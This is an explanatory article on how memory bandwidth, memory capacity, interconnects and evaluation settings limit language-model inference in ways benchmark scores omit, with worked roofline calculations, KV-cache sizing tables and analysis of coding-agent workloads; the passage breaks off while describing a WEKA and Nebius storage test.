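# Hardware and systems limits on AI progress that benchmark scores do not show

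## What does a benchmark score leave out?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for marking the answers. The tasks may be multiple-choice science questions, programming problems or jobs that a model has to carry out on a computer, and the score is usually the share of tasks the model gets right. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and researchers and policymakers use them to compare models and judge how fast AI is improving. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, calls automated benchmarks "a common measurement instrument" and adds that they cannot meet every objective an evaluator might have.

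Benchmark scores are usually reported without a description of the hardware the model ran on. The chips that run a language model determine how long an answer takes, what it costs and how many people can get one at the same time. Two models with the same score can differ greatly in all three. The physical limits are how fast data moves between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, how much data the memory holds, how quickly chips pass data to one another and, on a phone or a robot, heat and battery life.

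### What the evaluator decides

Evaluators can run the same benchmark in many different ways. The evaluator sends each task to the model, and a program or a second model marks the answer. Someone has to decide how long the model may work, how much text it may produce, how many tries it gets and whose servers it runs on.

Taking longer often has little effect on a benchmark score, because nobody is waiting for the answer. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, mentions a default time-out of ten minutes per response, but this is a technical setting rather than part of the task. Outside the test, speed can matter a good deal. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) gives the example of countdown links and start-up prompts that vanish before a slow agent has clicked on them. A standard report would record whether the agent succeeded, but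 not whether it would have been in time.

Evaluators also choose how many attempts a model gets. Under a common scoring rule, pass@k, a model gets credit for a problem if any one of k tries is correct, so a larger k cannot lower the score. When ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024, it ran the model once with 6 samples per puzzle and once with 1,024. Both the score and the cost were higher with 1,024 samples. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported both and made efficiency a required part of all later results.

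The hardware and software used to run a model also vary, and they can change its answers. Some companies save memory by storing the model's numbers less precisely, and some cut off long answers. The governments of nine countries and the European Union issue joint guidance on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two providers may serve the same model with "materially different capabilities".

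So it is somewhat misleading to speak of a model's score. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, argues that a result should be a sentence naming the model, the way of measuring, the software and the workload, rather than a single number. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) expresses the same idea as a formula. The measured quantity is A(M, π; D, I, E, H, B), the expected success rate of model M under procedure π, where D is the mix of tasks, I the information available to the model, E the environment it acts in, H the software around it and B the budget. In that study the basic budget is 131,072 tokens (units of text, often part of a word) for a mathematics or programming problem and 393,216 for a longer agent task. Because these are upper limits and a model may use far fewer tokens, the study also reports the tokens and dollars actually spent.

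A large inference budget hides how much compute a model needed to succeed, and a small one can make a capable model look weak. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that small budgets underestimate models more often as models improve, because better models can use a larger budget. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) adds that longer tasks need more tokens, so any fixed budget eventually runs out.

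Readers could correct for all this if evaluators published their settings, but mostly they do not. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, examined more than 100,000 reported results and found that nearly all lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. A much smaller audit, *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026), looked at eight benchmarks for AI agents and found that none of their papers reported the cost of running the models. The gaps matter less on simple tests. Epoch AI found that developers' published scores on one well-known set of science questions agree with independent runs.

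### One request, from input to answer

Tracing a single request shows where time and money go. A lawyer pastes a long contract into a chatbot and asks when either side may cancel it.

The model behind the chatbot is a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights and takes weeks on many chips. Inference, or serving, means running the finished model to produce answers, and it doesn't change the weights.

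AI chips are processors built to do very large numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives FLOP/s as the standard measure of their power. It is the number of arithmetic operations on ordinary (floating-point) numbers that a chip does in a second. Newer measures, such as the Inference Performance Index in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, also include memory and the links between chips.

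An AI chip's arithmetic units can hold very little data, so a model's weights sit in separate memory, and the chip must move each weight to the arithmetic units before it can calculate with it. Most data-centre AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor. Memory capacity is the number of bytes this memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that the chip can move between the memory and the arithmetic units. Memory can have a large capacity and still have low bandwidth. Quantization, which means storing each number with fewer bits, reduces both the space the weights take up and the amount of data the chip must move, but it can make the model's answers worse.

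When the lawyer's request arrives, software splits the text into tokens. The context length is the number of tokens the model is working with at once. It starts as the total for the contract and the question, and grows by one with each token of the answer.

The chips first process the whole input together, in a stage called prefill. Each weight read from memory applies to thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. For every token, the chips also save two kinds of intermediate result that later tokens will need, called keys and values, in a store called the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, explains that without the cache, the system would have to process the entire contract again for each new token of the answer. Prefill ends with the first token of the answer. The lawyer experiences it as the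 pause before any text appears, and engineers call the length of that pause the time to first token.

The rest of the answer comes from decode, the stage in which the model produces output tokens one after another. It ordinarily cannot produce several at once, because each token depends on all the tokens before it. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* explains that each token requires a full pass over every weight in the model and a full read of the KV cache. The chips do rather little arithmetic with the weights before fetching them again for the next token. The two stages therefore strain different parts of the machine. According to Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, arithmetic often limits the speed of prefill, while memory limits the speed of decode. A mixture-of-experts model reduces the reading by using only part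 of its weights for each token, but all the weights must still be in memory, since the next token may use different ones.

Reading the model's weights for only one user would be wasteful, so the operator processes many users' requests together, and one reading serves them all. The number of requests in the group is the batch size. Each conversation has its own KV cache, however, so every additional user takes up more memory and gives the chip more to read at each step. A large batch raises throughput, the tokens per second that a chip or system produces for all users together, but it tends to lower output speed, the tokens per second that any one user receives. Operators have to balance the two, and a firm that sells quick answers will choose a different balance from a firm that processes documents overnight.

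The weights of a large model do not fit in the memory of a single chip, so operators divide them among several. For every token, the chips must repeatedly exchange intermediate results over links called the interconnect, and a chip may sit idle while it waits for another's results. An interconnect group is a set of chips joined by the fastest links available, for example 8 in one server or 72 in one rack.

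The lawyer's request is finished when the last token arrives. A reasoning model would have taken longer, because it would have produced a long stretch of working before the visible answer, and all of that working is decode. An agent asked to compare the contract with forty others would take longer still, because it would make many linked calls to the model, open files and add what it found to a growing context. Engineers call this kind of use an agentic workload.

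A benchmark run can avoid much of the difficulty of serving a model to users. How To Scale Your Model points out that researchers can run multiple-choice tests without generating text or using a proper KV cache. Even when the model does write out its answers, the evaluator can use large batches that would be too slow for a user waiting for a reply.

### Best, affordable and deliverable performance

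Suppose two models, A and B, each solve 80 of 100 benchmark problems with no limit on time or budget. Model A runs on 72 chips, which together work on 30 problems at once and finish them in one minute. Model B runs on 8 chips, which together work on 80 problems at once and finish them in ten minutes. Each chip costs $3 an hour to rent. All these numbers are invented, as are the table's scores under limits. Those scores assume that a model does worse if it has to stop early.

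| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with no limits | 80 | 80 |
| Time per problem | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Cost per problem | 12 cents | 5 cents |
| Score with a limit of two minutes | 80 | 45 |
| Score with a limit of ten cents | 70 | 80 |
| Problems attempted per hour on 720 chips | 18,000 | 43,200 |

Best achievable performance is what a model can do when the evaluator sets no practical limit on time, money or attempts. The two models are equal on that measure, and a published table of scores would rank them equally.

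Affordable performance is what a model can do within a stated cost and time per task. The best model for someone who needs an answer in two minutes may not be the best for someone with a thousand problems and a small budget. *DolphinBench* (2026), a benchmark for the memory of AI agents, requires entrants to report both cost and delay because an operator can reduce either by increasing the other, through changes to the batch size or hardware. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends publishing the dollar cost of each verified success and a curve of success rates against deadlines.

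Deliverable performance is the total amount of work, at a given quality and speed, that the available hardware can do for all users. With only 720 chips available, model B gets through 2.4 times as many problems in an hour. This matters separately from cost because a firm may be unable to get more chips at any price, and its customers may then be unable to use a model even if it is excellent and cheap. If chips were in unlimited supply, the cost figures would already reflect the difference.

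Best, affordable and deliverable performance need not grow together. A laboratory can raise best performance with a larger model that needs more chips per user, but it can then serve fewer people. A new generation of chips may multiply deliverable performance while every benchmark score stays the same. Anyone who treats rising scores as a measure of AI's growing effect on the world is assuming that affordable and deliverable performance rise with them.

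### Does the omission matter?

Many evaluators deliberately leave out cost, for good reasons. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science distinguishes comparing models under identical conditions from finding out what a model is capable of, which requires drawing out its best performance. A government that wants to know whether a model could help with a cyberattack needs the second kind of evaluation, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay far more than an ordinary customer. More generally, somebody has to show that a thing is possible before anybody can make it cheap, so a first demonstration is worth reporting even if it was expensive.

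In the report that published o3's costs, ARC Prize argued that such costs would soon fall. It conceded that paying a person to solve the puzzles would have been cheaper, but it expected performance per dollar to improve dramatically, so it advised readers to plan for such abilities to compete with human work before long. Each generation of chips does more computation per dollar. If prices fall fast enough, everybody will soon be able to afford performance that is now absurdly expensive, and a forecaster who ignores cost will make predictions that are only slightly too early. Composite measures that merge many benchmark scores into one scale, such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, would then lose little by leaving cost out.

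This may well be right about price, but it is less convincing about speed and volume. Cheaper arithmetic does not make a chip's memory any faster, and a low price does not help a customer who cannot get capacity. If each new model uses more tokens per task to earn its higher score, the cost of a task can also stay high even as the cost per token falls. The important questions are how long it takes to get from the first success at any cost to widespread use, and whether that delay is getting shorter. Later evidence on prices, output speeds and the supply of chips tests the optimistic answer.

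## Why does memory bandwidth set the speed of a language model?

A chip can fetch a model's weights from memory and do arithmetic at the same time, so whichever takes longer determines how fast the model produces text. When a large model writes for a single user, fetching the weights can take hundreds of times longer than the arithmetic.

### The roofline model

Engineers work out which of the two matters with the roofline model, which the computer scientists Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009. Besides the chip's peak FLOP/s and its memory bandwidth, the model uses one property of the job, its arithmetic intensity. This is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Then:

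attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

Memory bandwidth limits the speed of a job that does few operations per byte moved, so adding arithmetic units doesn't make it faster. Above a threshold of operations per byte called the ridge point, peak FLOP/s becomes the limit. *XQUANT* (Tomar, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) defines the ridge point as peak FLOP/s divided by peak bandwidth.

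Take Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022. It moves 3.35 terabytes per second and does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its ridge point is about 590 operations per byte. Suppose it runs a model with 70 billion weights of one byte each. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. Per token, then:

- The chip reads 70 GB, which takes 70 ÷ 3,350 seconds, or about 21 milliseconds.
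- It does 140 billion operations, which take about 0.07 milliseconds.

The arithmetic intensity is 2 FLOPs per byte, far below the 590 at which compute would become the limit, so memory bandwidth sets the speed. The user gets at most about 48 tokens per second, and a chip with ten times the FLOP/s but the same memory would be no faster. Storing each weight in 4 bits would double the limit to about 96. Splitting the model between two chips that each read half of it would also double the limit, if passing results between them took no time.

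During prefill, when the model processes its input, all the input tokens share each reading of the weights. An 8,000-token contract therefore raises the intensity to about 16,000 operations per byte, and memory bandwidth no longer limits the speed. At the chip's peak speed, the arithmetic takes about 0.6 seconds, excluding attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Generating 8,000 tokens on the same chip would take at least 167 seconds.

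Measurements show the same split between prefill and decode. In *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper*, Siavashi, Maguire and colleagues (2026) ran four open models on a version of the H100 and read the chip's internal counters. In the main matrix multiplications, arithmetic throughput averaged 92% of peak during prefill and 7.9% during decode with one to eight users. Memory traffic during decode was at about 64% of its peak, so the chip was mostly busy moving data.

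The 7.9% figure overstates the useful work because the H100's 16-bit matrix instruction works on blocks of 64 rows, and each user fills only one row during decode. The chip pads the rest with zeros, and the counter includes the operations on those zeros. For one matrix multiplication in an 8-billion-weight model serving one user, the counter reading implied 6.9% of peak, but useful work was about 0.11% of peak.

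### What batching buys

Batching shares out the reading of the weights but not the reading of the KV caches, so the minimum time for one decode step is:

time per step = (W + B × K) ÷ memory bandwidth

Here W is the size of the weights, K the size of one user's KV cache and B the batch size. Each user gets one token per step. Suppose K is 1 GB in the H100 example. A single user gets about 47 tokens per second, while eight users get about 43 each, or 344 in total. Serving eight users instead of one therefore increases total throughput more than sevenfold and slows each user by less than 10%.

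Each added user raises throughput by less as B × K, the total size of the users' caches, grows. However many users the operator adds, throughput cannot exceed bandwidth divided by K, which is 3,350 tokens per second here. This chip would run out of memory long before reaching that rate. If the caches were negligible, arithmetic would become the limit at about 295 users.

With long contexts, serving many users at once can greatly slow each user's output. Siavashi and colleagues ran a 14-billion-weight model with 16,384 tokens of context, first for one user and then for 32. Counting all users' tokens, the average time per token fell from 10.1 to 2.38 milliseconds, so throughput rose by a factor of about 4.2. But a full step for all 32 users took about 76 milliseconds, so each user's output speed fell from about 99 tokens per second to 13.

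### A full rack

Companies serve the largest models on many chips at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. Nvidia lists the rack at 720 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second, with 13.4 terabytes of memory and 576 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

Kimi K2.6 is a mixture-of-experts model with about 1 trillion weights, of which it uses 32 billion for each token. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 500 GB. Epoch AI assumes requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and estimates the time for each stage as the longer of two times:

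arithmetic time = tokens × (2 × active weights ÷ 4-bit FLOP/s + attention operations per token ÷ 8-bit FLOP/s)

memory time = bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth

In prefill, attention takes 2 × (d_k + d_v) × context length × heads × layers operations per token, where d_k and d_v are the lengths of the key and the value in each attention head. A head is one of several copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel. In decode, Kimi works directly on a compressed form of the keys and values, which takes roughly three to four times as much arithmetic but much less reading from memory.

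Decode leaves most of the arithmetic units idle, and prefill leaves most of the bandwidth idle. Operators therefore use a trick called chunked prefill, in which the rack processes pieces of the next users' inputs while it writes the current users' answers. If the two overlap perfectly, the total time is the larger of all the arithmetic and all the memory traffic. With Epoch AI's numbers, for a batch of B users, that is:

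total time = max(1.5 × B, 869 + 0.5 × B) milliseconds

The two are equal at B = 869. Adding users raises throughput until that point, after which arithmetic is the limit and more users only slow each other down.

Epoch AI gives two values for one of the inputs, so the right-hand column below shows the results recalculated with the formulas above, using Kimi's 61 layers and 64 heads per layer. Times are in milliseconds for a whole request.

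| Quantity | Epoch AI | Recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the weights 1,000 times, shared by all users | 868 | 868 |
| Prefill arithmetic, per user | 1 | 1.07 |
| Decode arithmetic, per user | 0.3 or 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Reading the KV cache in decode, per user | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Users at the crossover, 8,000 input tokens | 869 | about 1,050 |
| Users at the crossover, 25,000 input tokens | 130 | about 180 |

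The lower value for decode arithmetic looks right, though Epoch AI describes it as the time for one step and it actually covers 1,000 steps. The crossover of 869 comes from the higher value. The gap at 25,000 tokens may arise because Epoch AI's final numbers use a more detailed calculation, in which some attention work cannot overlap with the rest. With either correction, the crossover still falls sharply as inputs get longer.

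In this calculation, memory limits the speed of writing even past the crossover, because each extra user adds 0.52 milliseconds of cache reading to decode and only 0.28 milliseconds of arithmetic. Arithmetic becomes the rack's overall limit at the crossover because the rack does prefill work alongside decode.

All this assumes a perfect machine, on which each user at the crossover would get more than 700 tokens per second. When Epoch AI spot-checked Moonshot's own service, it delivered about 35. To bring the formulas closer to reality, Epoch AI fitted them to 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same basic design. The best fit had chips reaching 65% of their peak arithmetic and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The estimated throughput of the rack fell from 640,000 tokens per second to 400,000. (Elsewhere Epoch AI puts the first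 figure at 610,000.)

The fit affects the crossover more than it affects throughput. Real racks fall further short on bandwidth than on arithmetic, so memory remains the limit up to a larger number of users. Applying the two percentages to the formulas moves the crossover at 8,000 tokens to between 4,500 and 8,600 users, depending on the inputs. The figure of about 870 users applies to an ideal rack and is not much use for running a real one.

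The fixed 5-millisecond delay also limits speed. Epoch AI attributes it to things like communication between chips and the scheduling of work. At 30% of peak bandwidth, reading all the weights takes 2.9 milliseconds, so with a small batch the delay is longer than the reading. Together they limit output to roughly 125 tokens per second without speculative decoding, a way of drafting several tokens ahead.

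The three fitted numbers are rough. The 30% also reflects time spent moving data between chips, so it does not measure memory alone. Before fitting, the formulas overestimated the measured speeds about fivefold on average. The largest Kimi experiments also used far fewer chips than a full rack.

An earlier model of inference from Epoch AI also implies that faster memory has diminishing returns when a language model runs on many chips. In Epoch's model, network latency is a critical bottleneck and output speed grows with roughly the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling every chip's bandwidth would make text appear only about 26% faster.

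### Long contexts

Two of Epoch AI's statements about long contexts seem to conflict. It says that attention arithmetic grows with the square of the context length, so long inputs reach the arithmetic limit sooner. But it also says that long requests, such as those in software engineering, are "more deeply memory-bound".

A long input can make either arithmetic or memory bandwidth the limit on speed, depending on the request. If the hardware has to process the input from scratch, it must compare each token with all the tokens before it, which takes a lot of arithmetic. If the input is mostly an old conversation whose keys and values are already in the cache, the hardware skips nearly all of that arithmetic, but it still has to read the whole cache for every token it writes.

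When Kimi K2.6 writes a 1,000-token answer with a context of 128,000 tokens, the same formulas give about 8 milliseconds per user for reading the cache over the whole answer. If all the input is new, the arithmetic takes about 105 milliseconds per user and becomes the limit once there are nine users. If all but the last 2,000 tokens are already in the cache, the arithmetic takes under 5 milliseconds per user. Memory is then the limit for any number of users, because each one adds more reading time than arithmetic time.

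Epoch AI models every request as a single turn with no earlier conversation to reuse. Under that assumption, only the first of its two statements follows from its formulas, but the second is probably a better description of how coding agents work. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, runs a test that replays real coding-agent sessions and reports that the cache supplies most of each request.

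Siavashi and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which at most 16 tokens of the input were new. Arithmetic throughput in prefill dropped from 92% of peak to 22.6%, and in some runs the chip behaved almost exactly as it did in decode. A speed test that uses entirely new inputs of fixed length can therefore overstate how well a chip with high arithmetic throughput will run agents.

### Faster chips, smaller gains

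If decode for one user depends only on bandwidth, a chip with ten times the bandwidth should write ten times as fast. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, tested this on four Nvidia chips with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, stored in 16 bits. He compared the time per token with the minimum that the chip's peak bandwidth would allow. The results for one of the models, Qwen-2.5-7B, with a context of 2,048 tokens were:

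| Chip | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Time per token (ms) | Share of peak bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 300 | 63.2 | 81% |
| L40S | 864 | 24.6 | 72% |
| A100 | 2,039 | 24.2 | 31% |
| H100 | 3,350 | 17.0 | 27% |

The H100 has 11 times the bandwidth of the L4 but was less than four times as fast. The A100 was only slightly faster than the L40S, which has well under half the A100's bandwidth. Across all 44 combinations of model, chip and context length that Chen could measure, the median share fell with each step up in bandwidth.

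Chen's explanation is launch overhead. A GPU runs a model as a sequence of small programs called kernels, nearly 300 of them per token in this case, and the CPU has to start each one. An H100 finishes each kernel before the next is ready, so it is idle in between, while a slower GPU is still busy when the next kernel is ready.

To test this, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the sequence of operations once and replays it without starting each one separately. He said in advance that his explanation would fail if the speedup was below about 1.15 times on the H100 or above that on the L4. The speedup was 1.26 times on the H100 and 1.03 times on the L4, so both results were consistent with his explanation.

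That is good evidence that launch overhead exists, but the overhead accounts for only part of the gap. In the ten repeated H100 runs behind the 1.26 figure, each token took 14.8 milliseconds on average, which corresponds to about 31% of peak bandwidth rather than 27%. At peak bandwidth, a token would take 4.6 milliseconds. CUDA Graphs cut the average to 11.8 milliseconds, which closed about 30% of the gap but left the chip using only about 39% of its peak bandwidth.

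Better software seems able to close most of the remaining gap. *FlashFormer* (2025) describes a program that runs the whole model as a single kernel. It reached roughly 82% of the H100's peak bandwidth for one user, compared with about 90% for simply copying data. Its best reported time for Llama 3.1 8B was about 5.6 milliseconds per token, at a context of 3,072 tokens, while Chen measured about 16 milliseconds for the same model on the same kind of chip. The low percentages in Chen's table are therefore mostly due to common software, and the roofline limit still holds.

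How much smaller weights help also depends on the software. On the L4, cutting Qwen-2.5-7B's weights from 16 bits to about 4 should have made it nearly four times as fast. Chen tried three software packages and got speed-ups of 1.05, 1.38 and 3.59 times. The fastest used kernels written for that generation of chip.

### The memory wall

The imbalance between arithmetic and memory is much older than language models. In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee called it the "memory wall". They reasoned that if processors and memory both improve exponentially, but processors improve faster, the gap between them also grows exponentially. Eventually a faster processor makes no difference, because it spends its time waiting for data.

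*AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 years of server hardware. Every two years, peak FLOP/s grew by a factor of 3, memory bandwidth by 1.6, and the bandwidth of links between chips by 1.4. Over the whole period, peak FLOP/s grew about 60,000-fold, memory bandwidth 100-fold, and link bandwidth 30-fold.

In a test of three older language models on an Intel processor, GPT-2, which generates one token at a time, took far longer than BERT-Base, which processes all its tokens together. The two models are about the same size and do about the same amount of arithmetic.

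The table below compares recent chips by how many tokens must share each reading of a weight before arithmetic becomes the limit, for a model that uses all its weights for every token. This is a fairer measure than the raw ridge point, which is a little misleading because a chip that calculates in 4 bits does more operations per second but also moves fewer bytes per weight. The GB200 and GB300 figures come from SemiAnalysis and the Rubin figures from Tom's Hardware.

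| Chip and number format | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak arithmetic (quadrillion operations/s) | Ridge point (operations/byte) | Tokens per reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 3.35 | 2 | 590 | 295 |
| GB200, 4-bit | 8 | 10 | 1,250 | 312 |
| GB300, 4-bit | 8 | 15 | 1,875 | 469 |
| Rubin, 4-bit | 22 | 50 | 2,270 | 568 |

On this measure, the gap hardly changed from the H100 to the GB200. It widened with the GB300, which has faster arithmetic but the same bandwidth. Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, has 2.75 times the bandwidth of the GB200 or GB300, but Nvidia increased arithmetic speed even more. The 50 quadrillion is Nvidia's figure for inference. With its lower figure for training, 35 quadrillion, the last column would be about 400, and the gap would have narrowed since the GB300.

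Memory bandwidth is still a bottleneck, but the old growth rates are a poor guide to how quickly the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth is changing now. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth available for AI is growing faster than total arithmetic capacity, at 4.1 times a year compared with 3.4.

Ma and Patterson (the Patterson of the roofline model) are more pessimistic. They argue that memory and the links between chips are now the main obstacles to inference, and that arithmetic is relatively easy to add. They cite Nvidia's chips, whose 64-bit arithmetic speed grew 80-fold between 2012 and 2022 while memory bandwidth grew 17-fold, and they expect the gap to keep growing.

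Ma and Patterson partly blame how companies design chips. Inference chips have historically been scaled-down versions of training systems, and training, like prefill, processes many tokens together. They say that at the start of 2026, no GPU or TPU had been designed solely for language-model inference.

High-bandwidth memory has also become more expensive, which makes the problem harder to solve. Its cost per unit of bandwidth rose by about 35% between 2023 and 2025 because taller stacks of memory are harder to make. Ordinary memory got cheaper over roughly the same period, but it is far too slow to replace high-bandwidth memory. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the energy needed to fetch data from a chip's main memory at roughly a hundred times that needed to fetch it from within the chip.

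Their diagnosis is convincing for decode, and so for how quickly a user sees an answer, but weaker for total throughput when inputs are new and batches are large. In Epoch AI's calculation for 8,000-token requests, the fitted throughput is about 65% of the ideal, the same as the fitted arithmetic efficiency, which suggests that arithmetic was the limit. A company that summarises new documents overnight may therefore still get more from extra FLOP/s, while one whose customers watch agents work through long conversations needs bandwidth and enough memory to hold all those conversations at once.

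## How does memory capacity limit context length and the number of users?

A server's memory limits how many people it can serve at once and how long their conversations can be. The users' KV caches share the memory left over after the model's weights are loaded, so the same server can hold many short conversations or a few long ones.

### The size of the cache

*HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of flash memory for language models, gives a formula for the cache of one request. For several users with equally long contexts, it becomes:

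KV cache in bytes = 2 × L × H × D × b × N × users

Here L is the number of layers in the model, H the number of key-value sets per layer, D the number of elements in each key, b the bytes per element and N the context length. The 2 is there because the chip stores both a key and a value.

Llama 3.1 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2024, has 80 layers. For every token, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, each 128 numbers long. At 2 bytes per number, that makes about 328 kilobytes for a token that is usually only a few letters of text. The table shows how many users fit on two kinds of eight-chip server once the weights, which take up 140 GB in 16-bit form, are in memory.

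| Context length (tokens) | KV cache per user | Users on eight H100s (640 GB) | Users on eight B300s (2,304 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 2.6 GB | 190 | 825 |
| 128,000 | 42 GB | 11 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 328 GB | 1 | 6 |

These are upper limits, since a real server also needs some working space. The last row is hypothetical because Llama 3.1 accepts only about 128,000 tokens. At the length in that row, one conversation would use more than twice as much memory as the model. Newer designs need a much smaller cache (Kimi K2.6 would need about 35 GB for a million tokens), but their weights are often much larger.

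When a model's weights fill much of a server's memory, a modest increase in memory can greatly increase the room for users' caches. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open model, has about 1.6 trillion weights, which take up roughly 800 GB at 4 bits each. That leaves 736 GB for caches on a server with eight B200 chips and 1,504 GB on one with eight B300s. The B300 server has 50% more memory but about twice as much room for caches. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), SemiAnalysis's test with recorded coding-agent sessions, found nearly the same ratio, with room for about 22 million tokens on the B200 server and 43 million on the B300 server.

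The roofline model has no term for memory capacity. Zhao and Liu (2026), in *Heterogeneous Computing*, propose adding a "capacity footprint", the bytes of memory that each request needs, including its share of the weights. They point out that a chip can fall well short of both its peak arithmetic rate and its peak bandwidth because it has run out of memory. An operator can add chips to get more memory, but the small batch cannot keep their arithmetic units busy. In their estimates for a 70-billion-weight Llama model, most kinds of agent need more memory per request than a single B200 has.

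### When the memory is full

The simplest response is to make new requests wait, but a queue can also fail. In LMCache, a program that manages stored context, each request used to reserve room for its whole history before it started. With enough long requests, the reservations filled the memory and no request could proceed. Quilici and colleagues report that in one test with 32 sessions running at once, the system froze after 28 requests, but completed 120 when LMCache reserved memory a piece at a time.

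An operator can also discard the cache of an idle conversation. The server can rebuild it later by running prefill on the history again, but this takes more computation and delays the response. A common rule is to discard the cache that has gone unused for longest, but *CacheWise* (2026), a study of real sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, warns that this can remove context just before the agent needs it.

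Moving the cache to slower memory is often better than discarding it. For a history of 32,000 tokens, AMD's serving software took about 0.32 seconds to reload the cache from the server's ordinary memory and about 2.5 seconds to recompute it. Quilici and colleagues also cite a test with DeepSeek V4 in which moving caches to ordinary memory gave 81.7% more output than recomputing them and cut average time per request by 46.6%.

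Flash drives are even larger and slower than ordinary memory. *Coda* (2026) describes a test system with a total of 136 GiB of fast memory for caches on its four chips, plus 384 GiB of ordinary memory and 2,048 GiB of flash. Coding agents' contexts were spread across all three, so some requests could start immediately while others had to wait for data to load.

Loading the cache can then become the bottleneck. In the agent sessions that *DualPath* (2026) examines, each call added only 429 new tokens on average, and the system could reuse 98.7% of the context. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it had to fetch about 22 GB of cache for every quadrillion operations. Eight chips that each did a quadrillion operations per second would need 176 GB per second from storage, but a 400-gigabit network link carries only 50 GB per second. The chips would spend most of their time waiting for data, with their arithmetic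 units and memory bandwidth unused.

How often this happens depends on more than total capacity. In the SemiAnalysis test, the B300 server ran 384 sessions and had 91% of their input cached in fast memory. The B200 server ran 196 sessions and had only 73% cached there, with nearly 20% more in ordinary memory. Yet both had room for about 112,000 tokens per session. A likely reason is that each chip in this set-up keeps its own pool of caches, and one or two very long sessions can overflow a small pool while other chips still have space.

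### Why agents need so much memory

A chatbot conversation may have a handful of turns, but a coding agent may call the model hundreds of times and sends the whole history with each call. In the sessions that Quilici and colleagues recorded, the median call had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output.

Reusing the cache avoids a lot of repeated prefill. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each adding 1,400 tokens to the context. If the cache is kept throughout, the chips run prefill on 140,000 tokens in total. If the server has to rebuild the cache from scratch on every call, they run prefill on about 7.1 million tokens, roughly fifty times as many.

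To get that saving, the operator has to keep the cache while the agent is doing something else. NVIDIA (2026) calls high-bandwidth memory the "most contested" tier of memory and lists an idle session's cache as one of the things that waste it. In the SemiAnalysis recordings, the median gap between calls was under four seconds, but about one in ten lasted more than a minute, probably because the agent was waiting for a person. Holding a cache for four seconds makes sense, but holding it for an hour may not, and the length of each wait is hard to predict.

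Reusable context takes up a lot of memory even for big operators. *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) covers two commercial coding agents with a combined peak of more than 27,000 active sessions. The reusable context in its recordings came to between 3 and 134 GB for the open model GLM-4.7, compared with 288 GB of memory on a single B300 chip.

Sessions with the same agent usually begin with identical instructions and tool descriptions, so the server can keep one copy of that part of the cache for all of them. But ordinary reuse works only up to the first token that differs. If the agent's software inserts the current time at the top of the prompt, the server can't reuse the cache after that point, even if every other word is the same. Lockwood (2026) complains in *What are KV caches really?* that simplified explanations overstate how useful caching is.

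Agents also start sub-agents to search files or do other narrow jobs. About 44% of the sessions in the SemiAnalysis recordings used them, typically four. *Capture the lifecycle* reports that sub-agents make 17.7% of model calls in OpenAI's Codex and as much as 86.5% in one of the commercial agents. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* explains that a sub-agent starts with fresh context, so its first call needs a full prefill. Several of these calls often arrive together, which delays the first token for other users. The burst may also push the main agent's long history out of memory, although the main agent will need it again as soon as its sub-agents finish.

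### The WEKA and Nebius test

In November 2026 WEKA, which sells storage software, and Nebius, a cloud company, published a test of how much a large flash store helps. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026), they ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on one server with eight B300 chips, serving 512 active sessions drawn from more than 5,000 real coding-agent sessions. They tested two configurations for eight hours each, one with caches only in the chips' own memory and one with a shared flash tier added.

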